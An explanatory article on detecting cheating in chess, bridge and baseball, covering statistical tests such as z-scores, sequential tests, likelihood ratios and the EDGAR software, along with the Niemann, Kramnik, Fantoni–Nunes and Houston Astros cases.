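The next table extends the calculation to more hints, alongside the best average score that Keren reports for each number.

| Maximum hints per game | Average score in the engine games | Rise in z over nine games |
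|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.3 |

With four hints per game, the engine wins almost every game, but its expected z-score is still below the level FIDE would accept as supporting evidence. The last column assumes the player uses every hint. In Keren's three-hint games, the player used all three only 44% of the time, so the real rise would often be smaller.

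The calculation is rough. The most valuable hints are probably moves that the player would rarely find. If he would find them only one time in four, each hint adds three quarters of a match, and nine hints raise z by 0.85. But grandmasters might gain less from a hint than the club-level engines in Keren's experiment did.

Testing more games makes the cheating easier to detect, but only slowly. If the player keeps taking one hint per game, the number of extra matches grows in proportion to the number of games, while the standard deviation grows with its square root. The expected z-score would reach 2.50 after about 175 games and 5.00 after about 700. By then, the extra wins would probably have raised his rating, and with it the number of matches expected of him.

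### A test that follows the order of the moves

The formula for *z* adds up matches without regard to which positions they came from. Turk and Polson point out that a cheat can exploit this by playing like an engine in the hardest positions and slightly below his strength in the easy ones. He can then end up with the same number of matches as an honest player, and so the same z-score.

Their alternative gives each position a difficulty *c* and each move a quality *q*, and calculates

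*A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁)*,

where *t* numbers the player's moves. The result is positive if good moves tend to come just after hard positions. For example, take three positions with difficulties 0, 1 and 0, and one good move with quality 1, while the other two have quality 0. If the good move comes just after the hard position, *A* is ½. If it comes just before, *A* is −½.

If the good move comes in the hard position itself, *A* is zero. This is a serious weakness, because a player who got help with a hard position would normally use it there. Turk and Polson assume instead that the improvement appears one move later, which they describe as a lag while the player consults the engine. Their full test combines six measures of this kind, but in their simulations *A* provided almost all of its ability to detect cheating. So the test may do much worse against cheats who use the advice at once.

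All of Turk and Polson's games are simulated. They contain no chess moves, only sequences of numbers for difficulty, quality and matches with the engine. The simulated cheats follow the pattern the test was built to find. The results show how the test behaves if the assumptions hold, but they cannot show how many real cheats it would catch.

A single simulated game gives little evidence of whether a player had help. The average value of *A* was 0.21 for players with moderate help and −0.01 for honest players, but individual games in both groups varied by about 0.40. The test therefore has to combine evidence from many games.

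#### A score that officials can check after every game

The more often officials repeat an ordinary test, the more likely they are to flag an honest player. An official who flags z-scores of 2 or higher at each of 44 separate events has about a 64% chance of flagging an honest player at least once. Officials could avoid this by deciding in advance to check only once, but they want to act as soon as they have enough evidence.

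Turk and Polson use a sequential test, which is designed to account for repeated checks. Each player begins with an evidence score of 1. After every game, the test estimates how often an honest player would produce a game at least that unusual, and multiplies the score by a factor based on that rate. A completely typical game, with a rate of 50%, multiplies the score by 0.64. A game with a rate of 1% multiplies it by 4.45. If the score reaches 100, the test flags the player.

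For an honest player, the factors average no more than 1, so the evidence score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets a bet in his favour. If more than one in 100 such gamblers reached $100 and then stopped, the whole group would average more than a dollar each, which is impossible without favourable bets. An honest player's chance of ever being flagged is therefore at most 1%, however often officials check.

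In one simulated match with blatant help, the score rose to 45 after four games, mainly because the fourth game was very unusual. The next five games were more ordinary and brought the score below 10. The tenth game was as unusual as the fourth and took the score to 173, past the threshold.

The guarantee applies to each player separately. Officials who monitor 1,000 players could still flag up to ten honest ones, and if 1 in 10,000 players cheats, the group probably contains no cheat. To make false flags as rare as they are with a z-score of 5, the evidence score would have to reach 3.5 million instead of 100. At the growth rate that Turk and Polson measured for blatant help, reaching that score would take about 48 games instead of 15. With moderate help, it would take more than 500.

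#### How much help the test would miss

In simulated matches of up to 60 games, the test detected blatant help 98% of the time, typically after 14 games. It detected moderate help 46% of the time and mild or subtle help less than 3% of the time. None of the 400 honest players reached the threshold.

Turk and Polson also varied the number of moves with help. Each match here had 40 games, with 40 moves per game.

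| Moves with help, per game | Share of the game | Cheats caught within 40 games |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | up to 13% | almost none |
| 8 | 20% | 15% |
| 12 | 30% | 79% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |

A cheat who gets help on fewer than about a fifth of his moves will therefore usually escape detection, even when the test covers 40 games and every assumption favours it. Keren's experiment used one to four hints per game, which is well below that share.

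Testing the order of the moves adds to Regan's totals but doesn't replace them. In another simulation, Turk and Polson measured how often each test ranked a game with help as more suspicious than an honest one, which guessing would do half the time. When the cheat took a little help on every move, the totals test was right essentially every time and the order test only 59% of the time. When the cheat kept the totals normal and changed only the timing, the totals test did no better than guessing, while the order test was right 95% of the time. A combined test was right at least 94% of the time against either cheat.

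### Accusations without proof

If a test misses most players who take a few hints, a suspected player can't clear his name with a normal score, however well he cooperates. Turk and Polson warn that reporting such a score as evidence of innocence would be "a serious misuse".

The best-known example began in September 2022, when Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup and withdrew from the tournament. Carlsen later said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating in online games when he was younger, but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Its report offered no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen, and Regan found no sign of cheating in Niemann's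 recent in-person games.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. A judge dismissed the case in June 2023, and the parties settled that August. In a notice that Keren cites, Chess.com announced that Niemann would return to its site. Carlsen acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game. FIDE later fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Nobody has established that Niemann cheated in person.

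Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik relied much more on statistics. In November 2023 he publicly suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points from 46 online blitz games was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability that an honest player would get such a result with the probability that a player who got it is honest. Someone who plays thousands of games against weaker opponents will have some remarkable streaks, and an accuser who picks out the best one is choosing a result that chance largely explains.

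Chess.com said it had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. An analysis by Polson and two other colleagues put the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6%. Turk and Polson ran their own test on simulated games with Nakamura's level of accuracy and a similarly erratic style, and it raised no false alarms in 400 runs. The simulation assumed honest play, so this result only shows that the test doesn't mistake that style for cheating and is not further evidence that Nakamura was innocent.

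Kramnik later accused other players, including the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American Daniel Naroditsky, a popular streamer. According to World Chess' *FIDE Suspends Kramnik Over Public Cheating Accusations*, Navara described the severe emotional impact of the accusations, and Naroditsky also spoke openly about the strain. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. The following month, the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission opened a case titled "Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik", according to its decision in *Case no. 12/2025* (2026).

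In July 2026 the commission banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. FIDE says the panel found him responsible for bullying, psychological abuse, unjustified public accusations and failing to cooperate with the Fair Play Commission's investigation, among other breaches. The panel dismissed the charges that he had acted dishonestly or damaged FIDE's reputation.

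The panel did not decide whether Kramnik's statistical method was valid. He had not fully disclosed it, so the evidence was incomplete. World Chess has published his work on the subject. The panel based its ruling on how he made the accusations. FIDE requires people to report suspicions confidentially, and its investigators must keep a complaint secret until they finish.

Kramnik says that FIDE is punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He has a point about the general problem, since the approved test would miss most of the help in Keren's experiment. But that is a reason to be more careful about naming individuals. If one hint per game barely changes a player's results on the best available test, a suspicious-looking run of games is weak evidence against any particular player. Kramnik has himself been accused. During a world championship match in 2006, his opponent's camp accused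 him of cheating, citing his visits to the toilet. FIDE later dismissed the allegations, and its ethics commission sanctioned the accuser.

Kramnik has appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which set a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September he also said he had sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

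## Secret signals between partners in bridge

A bridge player can cheat without help from a computer or a stronger player, because his partner already has the information he wants. Two partnerships play against each other, and each of the four players starts with 13 hidden cards. After an auction, one side has to win a stated number of tricks, or rounds of four cards. One member of that side, the declarer, plays both his own cards and his partner's, which lie face up on the table. The two defenders can each see 26 cards and have to work out who holds the other 26. If a defender can't see the ace of spades and learns that his partner doesn't have it, he knows that the declarer does. Boonstra and Meester (2024) explain in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* that top players combine many small clues, and that one more clue can lead to a series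 of deductions. A pair that shares even one bit of illicit information per deal can therefore gain a large advantage.

Partners may signal by their choice of card, as long as their opponents know what the choices mean. For example, a pair may agree to lead the lowest card from a suit that contains a high card, and the second-lowest otherwise. They may not signal with glances, gestures or sounds, or by how they put a card down.

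Organisers put screens across the table to stop partners from seeing each other. *Some Very Dirty Tricks* (Colapinto, 2016) traces the screens to a scandal at the 1965 world championship, where two British players faced accusations of using their fingers to show how many hearts they held. After accusations of foot signals in 1975, organisers also put barriers under the table. Partners can still signal through sound, or through the cards and equipment that both have to handle. Bob Hamman, a leading American player, told Colapinto that screens limit some channels but are not an adequate defence against "a determined adversary".

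### The accusations of 2015

The Norwegian professional Boye Brogeland spent two years on the same team as Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, a young Israeli pair. He had heard rumours about them, so he checked the online records of their deals. He found five or six that looked suspicious, too few, he thought, to accuse them. In August 2015, after the pair had changed teams, they knocked his team out of a major American tournament by one point. In the records of that match, he saw that Schwartz had led a club when Brogeland thought any top player would have led a heart, and that avoiding hearts had turned out to be right.

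Brogeland collected more deals in which the pair had made an illogical choice that worked. He took them to the European Bridge League and the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL), but their procedures were slow, and on 26 August he published his accusations on a website. Kit Woolsey, a professional player with a master's degree in mathematics who had investigated cheating for the ACBL, was not convinced. He thought the examples were an incomplete sample that made the pair look worse than they were.

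The better evidence came from video. The 2014 European championships in Croatia were the first tournament with full recordings online, and Brogeland had linked to some videos of the pair on his site, though he had found no signal in them himself. On 30 August, Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish professional and former criminal judge, noticed that the players put the board, a small slotted tray that holds the cards, in odd places near the opening in the screen. After watching several hours of matches, he believed that its position told the partner which suit to lead:

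| Position of the board | Suit to lead |
|---|---|
| Centre of the table | Diamonds |
| Pushed through to the partner's side | Spades |
| One side of the opening | Hearts |
| The other side of the opening | Clubs |

Cullin tried the code on his girlfriend, who doesn't play cards, and he says she predicted the leads every time. Woolsey confirmed the pattern within days. Fisher and Schwartz denied cheating. The European league found them guilty and banned each for five years and both from ever playing together again, and they did not appeal.

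Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch physicist and amateur player, then looked at Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, an Italian pair who had long been the top two players in the world. Five minutes into her first video, she noticed that they sometimes put the lead card down vertically and sometimes horizontally. After eight hours of watching, she suspected that a vertical card meant the player had another high card in that suit (an ace, king or queen) and a horizontal card meant he didn't. Woolsey tested a version of this on 85 leads, and it correctly predicted the card's direction in 82 of them.

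An anonymous tip about the placing of bidding cards led Brogeland to two more pairs. The Germans Alex Smirnov and Josef Piekarek admitted ethical violations, while the Poles Cezary Balicki and Adam Zmudzinski denied the charges.

The search also made other players nervous. Cullin went through his own videos and was relieved to see his cards lying in all directions. Hundreds of people looking for patterns in hours of video could well find one that arose by chance.

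### How strong is the evidence for a code?

Boonstra and Meester take up that problem with a likelihood ratio. They compare two explanations for the directions of the 85 leads. Under the code hypothesis, each player follows Mevius's code with probability *p* on every lead, and sometimes makes a mistake. If *m* of *n* leads match the code, the probability of the observed directions is

*P(directions | code) = pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ*.

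Under the random hypothesis, the direction has nothing to do with the cards. A player may still have a habit of putting cards down horizontally, so the chance of a horizontal card, *q*, could be anything from 0 to 1. Boonstra and Meester give all values of *q* equal weight. With *h* horizontal cards, this gives

*P(directions | random) = ∫₀¹ qʰ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʰ dq = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, h)]*,

where *C(n, h)* is the number of ways to choose which *h* of the *n* cards are horizontal.

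The paper uses 85 leads, 83 matches and 45 horizontal cards, and sets *p* at 0.9. The probability under the code hypothesis is 0.9⁸³ × 0.1², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Under the random hypothesis it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, so the likelihood ratio is about 4 × 10²⁰.

Boonstra and Meester print 4 × 10¹⁹, which is ten times smaller, probably because they used 82 matches, the number Woolsey published. Each match that becomes a mismatch divides the ratio by nine, so 82 matches give 4.4 × 10¹⁹. Either ratio is overwhelming, so the slip makes no practical difference. They add that a higher *p* would raise the ratio further, which is true up to about 0.98. Beyond that the ratio falls, reaching zero at exactly 1, because a single mismatch would then rule out the code.

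#### Correcting for other codes

Somebody can invent a code to fit almost any sequence of cards. An expert for Fantoni and Nunes demonstrated this with a rival code supplied by the defence. In that code, a vertical card meant that the suit contained an ace and a four, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or that Nunes was leading his only card in the suit. An accuser who can choose among millions of such rules after seeing the videos will find a good match even for an honest pair.

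Boonstra and Meester deal with this through the odds before the test. Let *ψ* be the probability that the pair cheats by turning the lead card, and *M* the number of codes they might plausibly use. If a cheating pair has at least a 1/*M* chance of choosing this one, then

*odds after the test = likelihood ratio × (1/M) × ψ/(1 − ψ)*.

They argue that *M* is small, because a useful code has to give the partner valuable information and be simple enough to use at the table. A code that reveals who has the two of clubs would rarely help. A code whose meaning changes with the deal number would be harder to use than a plain signal for the ace, and probably no better. Even if *M* is a million and *ψ* is one in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 4 × 10²⁰ leaves odds of about 40 billion to one in favour of the code.

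Another answer to the problem is to test the code on fresh data. Mevius developed and first checked her code on six of the pair's 13 matches in Croatia. The European league counted 59 usable leads in the other seven, after excluding three singletons (leads from a suit with only one card) and a card that changed position. All 27 vertical cards came from suits with another high card, and none of the 32 horizontal cards did. With *p* at 0.9, those leads alone give a likelihood ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁵. This figure needs no correction for other possible codes, because Mevius had already fixed hers.

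Boonstra and Meester applied the same method to the Houston Astros, a baseball team that banged a trash can to tell batters which pitch was coming, and got a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰ from two games in 2017. They assumed that innocent bangs would accompany at most a tenth of pitches, but bangs accompanied almost a third in those games. If they had allowed any rate of innocent bangs, as in the bridge case, the ratio would have been about 10⁸. Most of the original figure therefore comes from the number of bangs rather than how well they matched the pitches.

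### Why the court lifted the ban

In July 2016 the European Bridge League banned Fantoni and Nunes for five years each, and for life as a pair. They appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The evidence against them seemed statistically overwhelming, but in January 2018 two of the three arbitrators, or possibly all three on some points, upheld the appeal and set the ban aside (*Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League*, 2018). The standard of proof was "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE also uses in chess.

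The majority gave several reasons. Some cards lay diagonally, so a partner could not have read them reliably. Eight of the 112 leads contradicted the code. The code also fitted badly with the pair's legal system of leads, which treated the jack as a high card. The league's own statistical experts accepted that they might know only part of the code, and the majority would not punish players on the basis of a partial code that might be wrong.

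The majority also rejected the statistics, because they depended on which cards the league had counted. The league's expert had used only the 69 clearest of the 104 cards in the strictest calculation. Leaving out cards that don't fit makes any code look better. Kenneth Regan, who designed FIDE's chess test, had warned in a report for the players that how the cards were classified could bias the result.

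About 15 of the cards lay diagonally, between 20 and 70 degrees. Even if all of them count as mismatches, along with the eight contradictions, the code predicts 89 of the 112 leads. The table applies Boonstra and Meester's formula to this count and the others.

| Leads counted | Matches | Likelihood ratio at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 85, as printed in the paper | 83 | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 85, as counted by Woolsey | 82 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
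| 59 from matches Mevius had not used | 59 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 112, with diagonal cards as mismatches | 89 | roughly 10⁷ |

The last figure is still strong evidence that the direction depended on the cards, but it is now small enough that the starting assumptions matter. With ten plausible codes and a one in 100 chance that the pair cheats this way, the odds are about 10,000 to one in favour of the code. With a million plausible codes and a one in 10,000 chance, they are about 1,000 to one against it.

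The eight contradictions are a weaker objection than the majority thought, because a signal can be useful without being perfect. By the league's count, 42 of the 47 vertical cards came with another high card, compared with 3 of the 65 horizontal ones. A partner who knew the pattern would have learned about 0.6 bits from each lead.

The players had a better argument about how they used the information. Their bridge expert, who had studied more than 50 deals, said that the code could not have applied in 21 of them and that in five the pair made plays that even a middling player with the information would not have made. The league's bridge expert had reviewed only eight to ten deals and could only guess at the reasons. A likelihood ratio based on the direction of the cards leaves this evidence out.

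The court found only that the league had failed to prove that Fantoni and Nunes placed their cards non-randomly. It did not find that the placement was random, and it said its decision "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing". It left open whether better data could lead to a different result. The European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018) also gives the court's order that the league pay 80% of the costs.

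After the ruling, the EBL's president said the league would not accept Fantoni and Nunes at its events until April 2019, and that the ACBL's lifetime ban remained in force (Neapolitan Club, *EBL President speaks about Fantoni and Nunes’ Case*). The Court of Arbitration for Sport had noted that the ACBL based its sanction on a different alleged code, involving noises and the spacing of bidding cards. The Neapolitan Club also reported that the Italian federation cancelled its own three-year suspension of the pair.

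### Detection without knowing the code

The European league had to prove that the players used a particular code, and the players could dispute every detail of it. Investigators can avoid this by testing whether a pair's decisions succeed more often than they should if neither partner knows the other's cards. This test doesn't depend on whether the partners signal with a tray, a cough or a telephone. It is especially useful online, where there is no table to film.

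EDGAR, short for "Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach", is software that works this way. Each of its "detectors" counts the results of one kind of decision. One, based on an idea of Woolsey's, covers leads from a king without the ace or queen, in deals with a trump suit. This lead is risky, but it tends to work if the player's partner has the ace or queen. An honest player can't know whether his partner has either card, so he should sometimes be wrong. If the partner almost always has one of them, the player probably knew.

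Another detector covers even stranger leads, such as a low card from a suit headed by the ace and queen. The lead counts as a hit if the partner has a neighbouring high card and as a miss otherwise. According to an analysis quoted in ACBL District 11's *Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025), these leads miss about 52% of the time over millions of deals, whatever the player's ability. Beginners who make many of them are unlikely to be flagged, because their misses count in their favour.

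Suppose a cheat who knows his partner's cards would miss only 10% of the time. Each hit is 0.90/0.48, or about 1.9, times more probable for the cheat than for an honest player. Each miss is 0.52/0.10, or about 5, times more probable for the honest player, so one miss outweighs two hits. A record of 18 hits and two misses is about 3,000 times more probable for the cheat. If one online player in 50 cheats, the odds that a player with this record is guilty are about 60 to one. A record of ten hits and ten misses is about 27,000 times more probable for the honest player.

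Such evidence takes a long time to collect. The weakest players make one of these leads about once in 40 leads, and a player makes the opening lead on about a quarter of deals, so collecting twenty examples from one of them would take around 3,200 deals. The strongest players make them only once in 1,700 leads, so this detector alone would rarely be enough for them. EDGAR adds up the evidence from many detectors, covering bidding and later play as well as leads.

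The EDGAR Association, the nonprofit that runs the EDGAR software, explains in *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* that the software gives each incriminating or absolving action a weight, according to rules that a bridge player can understand. EDGAR then compares how well the total fits normal play with how well it fits collusion, but it does not calculate a probability of guilt. An analyst reviews every report that points to cheating.

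To test a new detector, the EDGAR Association first checks that it separates known cheating pairs from an equal number of pairs it considers honest. The developers then look for honest styles of play that the detector might mistake for cheating, and run it on thousands of other pairs to find false positives. This procedure is sensible, but the known cheats have all been caught already, and their cheating may be more blatant than average. Detecting them is therefore weak evidence of how many careful cheats the software misses.

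The EDGAR Association's *FAQ* acknowledges that the software may miss subtle or occasional cheating and cannot prove anyone honest. The software needs from a few hundred to several thousand deals to detect cheating, depending on how blatant it is. Existing records of play at physical tables are too unreliable for it to use, so it will not be suitable there until players commonly use tablets. A few hours of video were enough to expose Fisher and Schwartz's alleged signals, but only because Cullin happened to notice the right object.

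### EDGAR in the American league

The ACBL's board approved the software in January 2024 (Zayac, 2024), and the league began using it on 1 February. It put players into three groups: green for no cheating, yellow for further review and red for cheating "beyond a reasonable doubt". *EDGAR Update* (Sealy, 2024) reported that 96 of the first 7,226 players were red.

The league paused the checks that August. According to ACBL (2025), it ran almost no new ones between November 2024 and the summer of 2025, while it reworked its disciplinary rules. It then resumed them, and by the end of June 2026 it had checked everyone who had played online before February 2024. Sealy (2026) reports in *CBCD Update* that the league had requested checks on a total of 80,521 players, found 2,097 reds (2.6%), and charged or warned 2,012 people.

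The rate of red results depended heavily on whom the league checked. Up to August 2025, 5.4% of the players it selected had a red result, and complaints from other players had led to about three quarters of those cases. Over the next six months, when nearly all the red results came from random selection, the rate was 1.1%. The group selected through complaints had a higher base rate, which also made a red result in that group more reliable.

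#### Members' objections

Many members found it hard to believe that their friends had cheated. In *Letter from ACBL September 2024* (Jenkins, 2024), the league's executive director replied that independent experts had repeatedly tested the EDGAR software, that its accuracy "exceeds 99.9%" and that players could contest a charge before independent arbitrators. She called EDGAR "simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity".

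The letter doesn't explain what 99.9% accuracy means. If it means that the software flags fewer than one in 1,000 honest players, the software could still have flagged up to about 80 honest people among the 80,000 it checked, or roughly 4% of all the reds. The analysts' review may remove some of these mistakes, but the league hasn't published how many remain.

Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. In an early announcement, the ACBL promised access to the algorithm so that statisticians and programmers could see whether it worked. The EDGAR Association has published articles about many of the detectors and says an outside statistician has evaluated its methods, but the software is not open source. Full publication might help cheats adjust their play, although the association thinks it would be very hard to evade detection and still gain much from cheating.

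Arbitration offers a partial check. Mark Friedlander of the Institute for Bridge Arbitration, which hears contested cases, wrote in December 2024 that the league had not used EDGAR's statistics as evidence in arbitration. Instead, an investigator went through the accused player's deals and presented dozens of suspicious ones. The player can respond to each deal, and the arbitrators are bridge experts who can judge the explanations. But because the software has already flagged the player, the investigator may be tempted to pick deals that support the charge. Woolsey made the same objection to Brogeland's first examples. The arbitrators therefore also need to see the comparable deals in which the player guessed wrong.

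When Friedlander wrote, no accused player had won an acquittal. By July 2026, arbitrators had found two players not responsible, and Sealy's totals also list four dismissals. We can't tell from these numbers how many innocent people the league has punished, because most accused players never reach a hearing. Of those charged or warned, 1,133 received "fast-track" penalties, which apply unless the player asks for arbitration, and 665 received warnings. Many may have accepted these because they were guilty. Ray Yuenger, a member who has written several articles about the process, pointed to other reasons, including the shock of the charge, the cost and the threat of a heavier penalty. Friedlander said the $900 filing fee did not appear to be a problem, since only one person had claimed to be unable to pay and the institute was willing to reduce it.

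Other objections concerned the penalties. The ACBL's *2022 Summer National Board Report* (2022) compared EDGAR to a police radar gun and said that a player it caught would get a "cheating ticket" and a small suspension. The system the league later introduced could lead to much harsher penalties, including expulsion. Friedlander noted that some of the accused were experienced pairs who deliberately shared information, while others were confused and often elderly players to whom online bridge did not feel fully real. The rules did not let arbitrators take this difference into account.

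The league has since become more lenient. From August 2025, players who could show that they had not cheated after 2021 received lighter penalties, and those with fewer than 5,000 masterpoints (the league's measure of lifetime success) received only a warning. Suspended players could also ask local clubs to let them into ordinary games, but they could not earn masterpoints or play with a partner who had cheated.

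The ACBL has completed its first review but still calls players' reports "an essential tool" for finding misconduct (ACBL, 2026). It plans to check people who started playing online after January 2024 and to recheck the yellow cases and players who have served their suspensions. It has not yet decided how to monitor everyone else.

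## Live video as the source of the leak in baseball and televised poker

In baseball and televised poker, the teams' or organisers' own equipment already showed the secret on a screen, so a cheat only needed someone who could see that screen in time. Bridge partners who cheat, by contrast, have to find a way to reveal their own cards.

A baseball pitcher throws either fastballs or slower "off-speed" pitches, many of which curve or drop, and the batter has a fraction of a second to tell them apart. Traditionally the catcher, who crouches behind the batter, proposed each pitch with finger signals between his legs. The pitcher had to see these signs, so a camera beyond centre field could film them too. The rules let a team read the signs by eye, for instance through a runner on second base, but not with electronic equipment.

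### How the Houston Astros read the signs

Major League Baseball's *Statement of the Commissioner*, issued in January 2020, describes two methods the Houston Astros used to steal catchers' signs in 2017, the year they won the World Series. In one, used from the start of the season, staff in the replay room, where a team decides whether to contest an umpire's ruling, watched live video from the centre-field camera. They worked out which sign in the catcher's sequence was the real one and told the team's bench by messenger, telephone or a text to a smartwatch. A runner on second base could then read the signs himself and signal to the batter.

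About two months later, the players set up a quicker method. Alex Cora, the bench coach, had a technician put a monitor showing the same video just outside the dugout. A player watched it, decoded the sign and hit a rubbish bin with a bat. One or two bangs generally meant an off-speed pitch, and silence meant a fastball.

Everyone near the dugout could hear the banging. When opposing pitcher Danny Farquhar seemed to notice it, the players panicked and hid the monitor in an office before the game ended. In September 2017 the league fined the Boston Red Sox for sending signs to a smartwatch and warned all clubs, but the Astros continued their scheme through the World Series. It became public only in November 2019, when Mike Fiers, who had pitched for the Astros in 2017, described it to The Athletic.

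The league's investigators interviewed 68 people, including 23 current and former Astros players. The commissioner fined the club $5 million, the most the league's constitution allowed, and took away its first- and second-round draft picks for two years. He suspended the general manager, Jeff Luhnow, and the field manager, A.J. Hinch, until the end of the 2020 World Series, and the club then fired both. Luhnow denied knowing about either method, and the investigators found no evidence that he knew of the banging. Hinch disapproved of the monitor and damaged it twice, but never told the players to stop.

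The commissioner did not punish any players. Nearly all of them had taken part in the scheme or known about it, and he thought it impractical to work out how guilty each one was. He had also warned in 2017 that he would hold managers responsible. Holding managers responsible gave them a strong reason to supervise their teams, but the batters who had received the hidden help kept their places and their title.

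#### What a fan found in the recordings

The banging was audible in recordings of the games on YouTube. Tony Adams, an Astros fan, wrote a program that matched the league's time stamp for each pitch to the video and plotted the sound before it. According to the Star Tribune's *Astros fan charts team's cheating*, he logged 8,274 pitches from 58 home games and found bangs before 1,143 of them. No game before 28 May had more than six pitches with bangs, but the game that day had 28.

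Elmore and Matthews (2020), in *Bang the Can Slowly*, sorted 8,201 of these pitches by type.

| Type of pitch | Pitches | With a bang |
|---|---|---|
| Fastball | 4,225 | 97 (2.3%) |
| Change-up | 991 | 235 (23.7%) |
| Curveball | 977 | 270 (27.6%) |
| Slider | 2,008 | 538 (26.8%) |

The last three types are off-speed pitches. A bang therefore correctly signaled an off-speed pitch about 91% of the time, but silence gave the batter little information, because 42% of the pitches without a bang were also off-speed. On average, the bangs gave the batter about 0.1 bits of information per pitch, compared with 1 bit for knowing for certain whether a fastball was coming. This average includes games from before the banging began in earnest. Boonstra and Meester also used Adams's data for the likelihood ratio for these bangs given in the bridge section.

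### Whether the hitters gained

Elmore and Matthews compared pitches with and without a bang, allowing for differences between pitches and players. After a bang, the odds that a batter swung were about 27% lower. When he swung at an off-speed pitch, the odds that he hit the ball were about 80% higher, and the balls he hit left the bat 2.4 miles per hour faster. George Springer missed on 2 of 40 swings at off-speed pitches after a bang, compared with 31 of 95 without one. Ten of the 20 players showed no statistically significant improvement in making contact.

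These results show that batters used the signals, but not how many runs the team gained. Baseball Prospectus' *The Banging Scheme Hurt the Astros as Much as It Helped Them* estimated the value of every pitch, adjusting for the hitter and pitcher, and found a net gain of almost exactly zero. It attributes this to wrong signals, which hurt batters more than right ones helped them. The Astros' slugging percentage, the average number of bases per at-bat, was .503 when the signal was right and .385 when it was wrong.

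That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because it counts silence before an off-speed pitch as a wrong signal. The players may have had no information to pass on, and off-speed pitches are harder to hit anyway.

Three business professors, Joshua Downs, Deepak Somaya and Joseph Mahoney, found "no discernible evidence" that the Astros' advantage at home grew once the cheating began, according to Gies College of Business' *Research on Houston Astros scandal* (2024). They suggest that some players may not have wanted the help, that opponents took precautions, and that listening for a bang disturbed the batters' routine. Some players had told the league that the banging was more distracting than useful.

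Chernulich, Gauriot and Wooders (2026), in *The Value of Strategic Unpredictability*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the Astros' change from 2014–2016 to 2017 with that at other teams. The Astros' on-base percentage, the share of plate appearances in which a batter reaches base, rose by about 0.033 more than expected, and their slugging percentage by 0.057. They converted these gains into 194 extra runs, or 19 extra wins in a 162-game season at ten runs per win.

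The main difficulty is that, in the three economists' preferred version of the analysis, on-base percentage rose by about 0.052 away from home but only 0.013 at home, where the monitor and the bin were. The difference is not statistically significant, and the economists suggest that the Astros also stole signs on the road. If so, comparing home and away games would miss much of the gain. But the league's investigation describes no banging scheme at away games, and an improvement that appears everywhere could also come from better coaching or hitters reaching their peak.

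The size of the estimate is also hard to explain by the bangs alone. In a simple model by Chernulich and colleagues, a batter who knows every pitch in advance gains 0.035 in on-base percentage, a figure set to match their estimate. An imperfect signal provides that gain multiplied by the difference between how often the signal comes before off-speed pitches and how often it comes before fastballs. Adams's counts give a difference of 0.26 − 0.02 = 0.24, so the bangs would provide only about a quarter of the gain. Whistles and signals from second base may have added something. The bangs very probably helped some batters on some pitches, but 19 wins looks like an overestimate.

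The commissioner punished the club because it had broken the rules and made its games look unfair. He refused to guess whether the scheme had won any games.

### Guarding the picture

The Astros were not alone. According to Sports Illustrated's *MLB Set to Pass New Rules* (2019), one general manager said it was commonly understood that about six teams had trained cameras on opposing catchers in 2018. This also hurt honest teams, because catchers had to keep changing their signs, which slowed games down.

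The league's first answer was to monitor the telephone between the replay room and the dugout. In the 2018 postseason it also began placing its own people in the replay rooms. The rules for 2019 went much further:

- Clubs could no longer point their own cameras at the field from anywhere between the foul poles.
- Only the club's replay official would get a live broadcast feed, with a trained league monitor beside him to stop him from passing on signs.
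- Other screens in the clubhouse and bullpen would run eight seconds late, and clubs could not put any in the tunnels near the dugout.
- Each club had to give the league a list of its cameras, showing what each was for and where people could watch its picture.
- General managers and field managers had to sign a statement before and after the season that they knew of no plan to steal signs.

An eight-second video delay is much shorter than the fifteen minutes common in chess, but a catcher's sign is normally useless within a few seconds, once the pitcher has thrown.

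The code behind the signs stays useful for longer than any single sign. If the third sign in each sequence is the real one, someone can work that out from delayed video, and it remains true until the catcher changes the system. A runner on second base can then use the code to read the signs he sees. The delay would have defeated the Astros' bin-banging, but not necessarily their earlier method. The league had forbidden clubs to decode signs from any screen during a game, but it had to rely on human monitors to enforce the ban.

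The league found no violations by the Astros in 2019. This is only modest evidence that the new controls worked, because the club had already stopped decoding signs in the replay room during 2018, when its players decided this no longer helped.

### Removing the signs

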